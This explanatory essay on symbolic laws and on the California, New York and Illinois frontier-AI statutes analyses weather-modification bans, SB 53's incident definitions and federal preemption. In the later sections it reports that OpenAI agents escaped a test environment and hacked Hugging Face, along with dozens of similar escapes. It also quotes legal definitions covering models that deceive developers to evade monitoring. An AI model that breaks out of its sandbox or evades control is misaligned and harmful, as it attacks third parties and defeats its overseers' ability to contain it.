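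Opposition to a law is still a useful test of whether people expect it to affect them. Facial recognition companies hired lobbyists to overturn Virginia's ban, so they must have expected it to hurt them. A lobbyist for the Phoenix area's public utility opposed Arizona's weather bill, telling legislators that the utility wanted to keep cloud seeding available, according to Pluribus News' *Conspiracy theories inspire geoengineering prohibition bills*. But The Economist's *Marjorie Taylor Greene wants to stop them from making it rain* (2025) calls such bans a "cost-free" signal in many states, because only a few states seed clouds.

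Sunstein (1996) was more hopeful, arguing in *On the Expressive Function of Law* that a law can change social norms by expressing a position, and so change behaviour without much enforcement. A smoking ban that no inspector enforces may still make it seem rude to smoke in a restaurant, and give other diners the confidence to complain.

### What can zero violations prove?

Supporters of a ban may point out that nobody has broken it. This is stronger evidence that the ban works if many people would have done the forbidden thing without it.

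Suppose that without the law, violations would occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year. If the law is useless, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. If the law prevents every violation, that probability is 1. The ratio of the second probability to the first, e^(rt), is the factor by which seeing no violations favours a fully effective law over a useless one.

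The table works this out for five years. The last column is for someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely.

| Violations expected without the law | Chance that a useless law shows none | Factor in favour of the law | Probability that the law works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a century (*r* = 0.01) | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |
| One a decade (*r* = 0.1) | 61% | 1.65 | 62% |
| One a year (*r* = 1) | 0.7% | 148 | 99% |

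Florida is close to the first row. The only known weather modification there in the 68 years before the ban was the citrus growers' attempt in 1957, which suggests a rate of about 0.015 attempts a year. A clean record of a year and a half is therefore only 1.02 times as likely if the ban works as if it has no effect. The airport reports and the 20,000 complaints add little evidence, because they would probably have turned up nothing without a ban too. Edward Parson, one of the law professors who praised the Texas permit proposal, says in Free Malaysia Today's *Proposed ‘weather control’ bans surge across US states* (2025) that such bills often try "to prohibit something that is not happening".

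The rate may have risen recently. Rainmaker, a Californian company, ran cloud-seeding experiments along the Gulf Coast as late as March 2025, according to States Newsroom's *Weather modification bills, fueled by ‘magic’ and conspiracy theories, advance in Louisiana* (2025). But even if somebody would have tried cloud seeding in Florida once every five years, the factor would be only about 1.35.

Pooling the states gives slightly stronger evidence that cloning bans work. Since 1997, American states have spent a combined total of roughly 1,100 years without a cloning ban and 350 years with one. The best-documented project in a state without a ban was Mark Hunt's laboratory in West Virginia, which never got close to a pregnancy. If we count it as one attempt anyway, we would expect about a third of an attempt in the states with bans if the bans did nothing. The absence of any recorded attempt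 in those states is about 1.4 times as likely if the bans were fully effective as if they did nothing, which is weak evidence after more than a quarter of a century of legislation.

These figures assume that officials would notice every violation. If they noticed only one in twenty, the factor in the table's last row would fall from 148 to about 1.3.

Even if people would often break a law without its deterrent effect, a record of no violations leaves some doubt about how well it works. If they would otherwise break it once a year on average, and the law prevents 90 percent of violations, there is a 61 percent chance of seeing none in five years. The remaining 10 percent matters if a single violation would be a disaster.

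Better evidence has to come from places or periods without the law. In Texas, for example, news photographers went back to using drones after a court blocked enforcement.

### How the weather bills spread

A state considering a ban would ideally look at how it had worked elsewhere. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied how antismoking rules spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished four reasons why one government's decision may affect another's:

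- Learning, when officials look at what a policy did elsewhere. Someone who sees another person touch a hot burner learns not to touch it.
- Economic competition, when officials worry about losing business to their neighbours or hope to gain some.
- Imitation, when officials want to resemble another government, much as a child jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.
- Coercion, when a higher level of government uses money or preemption to change what a lower one does.

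They found evidence of all four. Smaller cities were more likely to imitate, and the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others.

Legislatures can learn from a policy only if they can observe its results. In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021), Shipan and Volden list observable experiments, time, and policymakers with the right incentives and expertise as the conditions for good policies to spread. A ban on something nobody does is hardly an experiment, because it looks equally successful everywhere. Shipan and Volden also note that officials may take the lack of repeals as a sign of success, but that sign is unreliable here because nobody has much reason to repeal a ban that burdens no one.

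The weather bills show signs of copying. The Louisiana Legislature's *Louisiana Atmospheric Protection Act* (2025), or House Bill 608, defines "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Its list of "entities" that may not modify the weather includes artificial intelligence, along with individuals, universities, fire districts and clubs. Under the original bill, violators could have faced prison. The bill also defines "atmospheric activity" to cover experiments conducted by humans, machine learning or AI, but never uses the term again.

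*The Rhode Island Clean Air Preservation Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the state's General Assembly that January, has nearly the same definitions. Its list of entities also puts "program", "fire district" and "club" next to each other. Both bills limit radio signals to -75 dBm, about 32 trillionths of a watt, and describe this as "five bars on a cell phone". The drafters are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently, even if they each decided on their own to ban cloud seeding.

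A year later, the Kansas Legislature's *Clean Air Preservation Act* (2026) proposed the same signal limit and the same definition of machine learning. Its shortened definition of cloud seeding mistakenly calls it "a type of precipitation", and its title bans "cloud setting". The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Clean Air Preservation Act* also covers atmospheric experiments by AI. Aton describes an Iowa bill that would ban "deliberate manipulation or alteration of the environment", a phrase that also appears in the Louisiana bill.

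None of this shows who wrote the original. Pluribus News could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the bills, and several sponsors said the idea came from constituents. *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering* (Harvey, 2025) reports that far-right and anti-vaccine groups were part of the push. The Louisiana bill's sponsor, Kim Coates, described it as part of a wider effort in Republican-led states, though two of the Rhode Island bill's main sponsors were Democrats.

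Some legislators adapted the idea. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 473* (2025) began as a ban on weather modification, but an amended version exempts cloud seeding. Legislators seem to have read the text more carefully where someone might want to use the technology. In Louisiana, a House committee replaced a bill's prison terms with a $200,000 civil penalty, according to the Louisiana House Legislative Services' *Digest* (2025), but the bill still defined AI. Louisiana enacted its ban that year through a different bill.

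### How an unused law can displace a better one

The simplest way for a law to have an effect without punishing anyone is to repeal an earlier law. The Kansas bill would have repealed 24 sections of the state's weather modification law. Florida and Louisiana repealed their licensing systems when they passed their bans, so they have no permit process ready if someone later proposes a project worth allowing.

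A weak law can also preempt stronger ones. Shipan and Volden describe how tobacco companies responded to increasingly strict city smoking rules by pushing for state laws that overrode them.

Edelman's theory predicts a less visible displacement, in which a symbolic law calms the public and reduces demand for a real one. The weather bans do not fit this well, because Floridians sent in thousands of complaints after their state's ban passed. The law seems to have encouraged people to look for a threat. Joshua Horton, a geoengineering researcher at Harvard, told Pluribus News that the bans would have little immediate effect. He expects a serious debate about solar geoengineering within 15 to 20 years, and thinks the bills are "muddying the waters" for it.

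### Signs that a law prepares a state to act

If we cannot tell from prosecutions whether a law prepares officials to act or is purely symbolic, five features of its text may help.

A budget and named staff mean somebody has the job of carrying out the law. They also cost money, which makes legislators less likely to vote for them as a gesture. A requirement to write rules forces an agency to decide what vague words mean before a dispute arises. A measurable trigger, such as a quantity released or a number of people injured, lets everyone tell when the law applies.

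The most useful feature is a duty that someone can breach even if the event the legislature fears never happens. An operator who must file a report every year can comply or fail to comply each year, so auditors can learn within a few years whether the duty works, as GAO did with the federal weather modification reports.

The table applies these signs to three weather bills, including the Wyoming Legislature's *Clean Air and Geoengineering Prohibition Act* (2026), which the state House declined to consider.

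| Sign | Wyoming | Kansas | Louisiana House Bill 608, as filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $500,000 | None | Only money from fines |
| Named staff | Two positions | None | None |
| Rulemaking | Required | Police and air guard must write an enforcement policy within 120 days | None |
| Measurable trigger | None | Only for radio signals | Only for radio signals |
| Duty someone can fail | State must monitor aircraft, balloons and satellites | Owners must pay for radio tests | Owners must pay for yearly radio tests |

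The Wyoming bill was the most serious of the three by these signs, but its two new employees would have had to help monitor every aircraft entering the state's airspace and every satellite above it. The Kansas and Louisiana bills have a precise trigger, but it concerns phone signals rather than the weather. The signs can show that legislators expected somebody to act, but not whether the action would be useful.

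The idle weather boards in Pennsylvania and Wyoming showed that an institution does not stay ready forever. An agency that waits decades for a rare event probably needs regular work, such as reviewing reports or running exercises, so that its staff remember what to do.

### The case for symbolic laws

Citizens may reasonably want the law to record what they consider unacceptable as well as to manage risks, and an elected legislature is the obvious body to do that. Few people would repeal a ban on selling votes just because nobody in their state had ever sold one. Coates argued that Louisianans had never given anyone permission to experiment in the air above them, and evidence that the experiments are safe would not answer that objection.

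Acting early also means that anyone who wants to use the technology has to persuade the legislature first, which California's cloning committee saw as a practical advantage of a permanent ban. If Sunstein is right about norms, the ban may also discourage scientists and investors from starting work they would later defend. This effect would be hard to detect, so a lack of evidence for it should not count heavily against the law.

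But Sunstein himself thought legislators should reject a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. A ban that makes a harmless experiment a felony, or repeals a working permit system, has bad consequences even if no one is ever prosecuted under it.

The effect on norms is also uncertain. Nadler (2017) argues that how people respond to a law depends partly on which groups they are committed to. A ban on weather modification may therefore strengthen the views of people who already distrust the government without persuading anyone else.

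Bans on cloning a child are easier to defend than the weather bans, because almost everyone agreed with them and those that left research alone did little harm. But a law can do less to change a norm when almost everyone already agrees with it.

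## What do the state frontier-AI laws require, and have they been enforced?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophes that frontier AI might cause. Unlike the weather bans, these laws impose duties that companies must meet every year. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state.

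Only California's law was in force in 2026, and nobody appears to have paid a penalty under it. Its first serious test came that July, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and hacked another company. California officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack, but the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it in November.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California's first frontier-AI bill was much stricter than the state's current law. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both. The first, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to test these models before and after release, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers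 Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

The bill's final text required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, so a careful developer would have had a defence. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, therefore overstates the bill when it also lists strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm however careful they had been. A careless developer whose model did serious harm could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

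Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought it unwise to rely on promises that companies could drop. A duty of care also covers dangers that legislators have not thought of, because a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done.

Opponents doubted that the computing power used to train a model is a good measure of its danger. They also worried that developers who let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might be blamed for uses they could not control. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened, an unusual step that Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

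Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. But in his veto message Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later, he signed its successor, SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

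### From liability to disclosure

After the veto, experts convened by Newsom recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public officials would check their claims. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow these recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

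*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind disclosure requirements. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It also partly answers Gervais's worry about regulating a technology while its development is still unpredictable, since a disclosure rule does less damage if it is misdirected.

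Disclosure requirements were also easier to pass because companies could accept a legal duty to keep publishing safety frameworks more readily than liability for a disaster. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published such frameworks voluntarily by early 2025, and legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already doing so.

Lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53, and legislators traded away safety and liability provisions, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote. The official sponsors were advocacy groups, including Economic Security California Action and Encode (California Legislature analysis, 2025).

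New York went through a similar change. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, the law firm Davis Polk reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law.

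Illinois adopted much of the same text in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law also requires annual independent audits, which advocates had failed to get into either earlier law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI endorsed the three-state pattern as "reverse federalism", in which states in effect set a national standard.

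New York and Illinois can't have learned much from the results of California's law, which was three months old when Hochul signed New York's amendments and six months old when Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. This looks more like what Shipan and Volden call imitation. But copying has a practical benefit, because developers that sell one model nationwide want the same rules everywhere. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, and few companies would build a separate model for the rest.

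Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, but neither appears to have become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the bills as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, sponsored Michigan's House Bill 4668, so interest in the idea is not confined to one party.

### What the three laws require

The table compares the laws. California's column follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The other columns rely mainly on law firm summaries, including Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

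| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Nearly identical definition |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, with the same contents | Yes, from 2028 |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Required |
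| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Apparently none beyond general labour law | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state financial regulator | Attorney general |
| Accepts equivalent federal rules | For incident reporting | For incident reporting | For some duties |
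| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each carrying out a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training a model in stages.

California's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year from January 2027 on whether to change SB 53's definitions to keep its thresholds up to date. The department can only recommend changes, whereas California's cloning law let the health department update the details itself. SB 53 has no expiry date, so this yearly review is the main thing that will prompt legislators to revisit it.

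By "catastrophic risk", the law means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
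- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

A safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the weights from theft, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using models inside the company. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks but does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

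Suppose a developer promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model after only one has tested it. The developer could owe up to $1 million. A competitor that promised only to "consider" outside testing could skip it and owe nothing. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Companies can also weaken a promise later if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

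California also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

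Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold. A start-up that trained a very large model and hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty, but a whistleblower can sue a developer for retaliation. If the whistleblower shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened this protection by limiting it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who happened to notice a danger would have to rely on older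 labour law.

Illinois's audits could help with vague or broken promises, but perhaps less than one would expect of an audit. Latham & Watkins describes them as compliance audits, so an auditor might confirm that a developer had followed the law and its own framework without judging whether the framework was any good. The audits also start two years after California's law took effect, although the delay gives the state and the industry time to find people who can do them.

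All three states left room for federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document satisfies the state's duty to report incidents, but breaks state law if it then fails to comply with that document. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could lose the information it passed the law to get.

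### Why the OpenAI hack did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Pho, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The decision is easier to understand from the law's definition. A critical safety incident is any of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
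2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody appears to have been physically hurt, so the third category did not apply. The damage was also far below the scale that the second requires. The fourth category comes closest. Its exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and a test of hacking skill is not necessarily one of those, so the exception might not have helped OpenAI. But officials would still have needed evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

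The definition therefore leaves out most near misses, which are probably the most useful incidents to study because they can reveal the same weaknesses as disasters with much less harm. SB 53's whistleblower section is slightly broader, since it counts stolen weights that lead to property damage, not just injury, but legislators apparently did not carry this over to the duty to report.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have helped, because the developer would not have had to report the event at all. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the state's definition of a critical safety incident uses the same wording for loss of control and deception.

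Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. He may be right about this incident, because SB 1047 would have made it reportable for a model to act on its own, without a user's request, if that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe, even if no one was injured. However, legislators could have broadened the reporting duty without the liability that made SB 1047 so controversial.

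In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a year after opposing it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also describes the request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had an obvious reason to seem cooperative at the time, and stricter rules would also bind its competitors, but neither fact makes the request a bad idea.

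There have been other incidents like the Hugging Face hack. By November the governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If most of them also hurt nobody, developers may not have had to report them either.

### What the agencies have done

There is no official public count of the critical safety incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. If that summary lists few incidents, readers will not know whether few occurred, whether developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or whether they failed to report. California lacks separate records to check the reports against, which GAO had for weather modification, although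 members of the public can also report incidents.

The number of published frameworks is a poor measure of the law's effect, because the leading developers had published theirs before it passed. A better measure is whether the frameworks became more or less specific once they were binding.

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no money to review reports and does not require it to hire anyone. The office mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. It has gained at least one person who knows frontier AI, since Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has moved there, but it will need more people with that knowledge if the number of reports grows.

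New York's act gives its regulator a stronger position by creating an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and letting that office write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that this power and the 72-hour deadline set the act apart from California's. The office has opened registration for large frontier developers before the law takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Registration is a modest step, but the office can use it to learn which companies to expect reports from.

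Housing the office in a financial regulator may also help states share confidential AI safety reports securely. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could do this through an existing platform for financial regulators. They could then more easily catch a developer that reported an incident to New York but not to California.

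Illinois had no frontier-AI requirements to enforce in 2026. Its whistleblower protections and a duty to file disclosures with the state begin in January 2027, and safety frameworks become mandatory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Two lawsuits in November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 after the Hugging Face hack, and did not need a report under SB 53 to do so. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 2 October his office had subpoenaed the company for more information about its security.

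Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are and that its poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also blames the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

These accusations have not been proved, but they show that a state can act on an AI incident that its frontier law does not make reportable. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while California's general consumer law already bans misleading people about a product, whatever the size of the resulting accident. A safety framework could still be useful in a case like this, because lawyers could compare the company's written promises with what it did.

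Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, had filed a lawsuit in San Francisco that asked for much more. It seeks to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

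The nonprofits' suit does not depend on the attorney general, but it puts less pressure on the companies than private suits do under Illinois's biometric law. California's unfair-competition law lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of their money, but not damages that would grow with each user. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they themselves lost money or property.

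The companies can argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than stop development. The nonprofits can cite SB 53 itself, which says that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Even so, a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a statute that does not mention AI. Using executives' warnings as evidence against them also has a drawback. Disclosure laws depend on candour, and companies will be less candid about risk if doing so leads to lawsuits.

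### Is disclosure too weak?

The hack is the best evidence for critics who think the definition is too narrow, but they have other complaints. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could comply with a one-paragraph report and then delete the logs that would show why its agents escaped, unless another law required it to keep them.

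The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. A developer might reasonably worry more about the publicity than about the fine.

Defenders of SB 53 mostly see it as a first step. Ziosi and colleagues say others should follow, and that California must make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute generally favours free markets, so its support suggests that disclosure has a broader appeal than SB 1047 did.

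California has begun to take the next step. In September 2026 Newsom asked experts to recommend changes and told agencies to speed up work on independent oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). He had recently signed two bills that should make audits easier. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

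The resulting proposals go much further than SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and expand incident reporting. It could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 also included shutdown and compulsory testing provisions.

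The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. A bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and more stages of development, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

This sequence partly supports the theory that disclosure leads to better laws, since California had detailed proposals four months after the hack. But the public apparently did not learn of the hack through SB 53's reporting system. OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which the law did not require it to report. If a company had kept a similar escape secret, California might have learned nothing from it.

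### Is it needless?

Other critics want less state regulation of AI, or none. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states were importing European-style rules that could harm small-business innovation and American competitiveness. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* describes state AI policy as a "regulatory briar patch" of fear-based laws that threaten an industry before it can develop.

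These objections are stronger against state AI laws in general than against these three. Small businesses fall below the $500 million revenue threshold and rarely train a model with 10^26 operations. Most of the requirements also weren't new to the leading developers, which were already writing frameworks.

SB 53 may add only paperwork if responsible companies would have published frameworks anyway, and Bonta's suit suggests that general law can deal with a company that misleads people. The best reply is that companies are most tempted to abandon voluntary promises when competition is fiercest. A developer that falls behind may want to skip a test it promised last year. SB 53 requires it to run the test or explain publicly why it changed the promise, even if no one has been hurt.

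There is little evidence yet on whether these laws work. At the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for eleven months, and the one well-documented incident fell outside its reporting rules. The direct costs to developers are also unclear but probably small for companies of this size.

A more practical complaint is that developers now have to follow several sets of rules. Wiley's lawyers call New York's act "another unique state standard". The differences so far are manageable. A developer that reports within 72 hours everywhere also meets California's normal 15-day deadline, and Illinois's annual audit doesn't conflict with the other two laws. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic AI risk. But if California adopts shutdown orders or limits on self-improvement and the other states don't, the three laws will no longer be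 close copies, and Thierer's case for a single national policy will be stronger.

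## Can the federal government override state frontier-AI laws?

Congress could replace the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single federal statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one. President Donald Trump has used an executive order to pressure states that regulate AI, but an order cannot repeal their laws. Courts could strike down some of the laws' duties, most plausibly because they force companies to speak. Nobody appears to have challenged any of the three laws in court yet.

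### The 2025 moratorium

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the federal budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to develop or use. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

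No state had enacted a frontier-AI law by then. Had the moratorium passed, the three later laws would have been unenforceable while it lasted, and no federal safety duties would have replaced them. This probably made the moratorium hard to defend. Republicans looked for another way to pass preemption that November, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported, but did not succeed.

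### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have imposed federal safety duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could have kept general laws and laws about how people deploy and use AI.

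Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The word caused some confusion, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws. But a state's law is overridden for as long as the state cannot enforce it, even if a federal law contains much of the same text.

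Much of the text was the same. The draft required published safety frameworks and copied California's deadlines for reporting incidents, which would have replaced the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. It would also have ended those two states' requirement that large developers keep the state informed about their ownership. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

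California would also have lost AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Other laws were harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but one requiring companies to train their chatbots differently might not have.

Supporters of a single standard can point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state, and that a catastrophe would cross state borders. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that no state attorney general can see. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a "federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Varghese, Baby and Stempel (2026) reported that California's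 attorney general has warned against relying on Congress alone, given its years of delay on data privacy.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill's preemption section has no expiry date, but it covers only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas.

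The sponsors aimed this section at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But courts would start with the statute's words, and "new" is ambiguous. It could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any duty that federal law does not already impose. The Roundup case depended on a similarly short phrase. The sponsors could avoid years of litigation by naming the state laws they want to displace.

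The table shows how the three proposals would probably affect state powers. The two bottom rows cover ideas that California has not enacted.

| State duty or power | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Falls | Falls for three years | Falls |
| Incident reports to the state | Falls | Falls for three years | Falls |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Falls | Falls for three years | Falls |
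| Whistleblower protection | Unclear | Unclear | Probably survives |
| General consumer law | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Rules for businesses that use AI | Falls | Survives | Survives |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Falls | Falls for three years | Not expressly preempted |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Falls | Unclear | Not expressly preempted |

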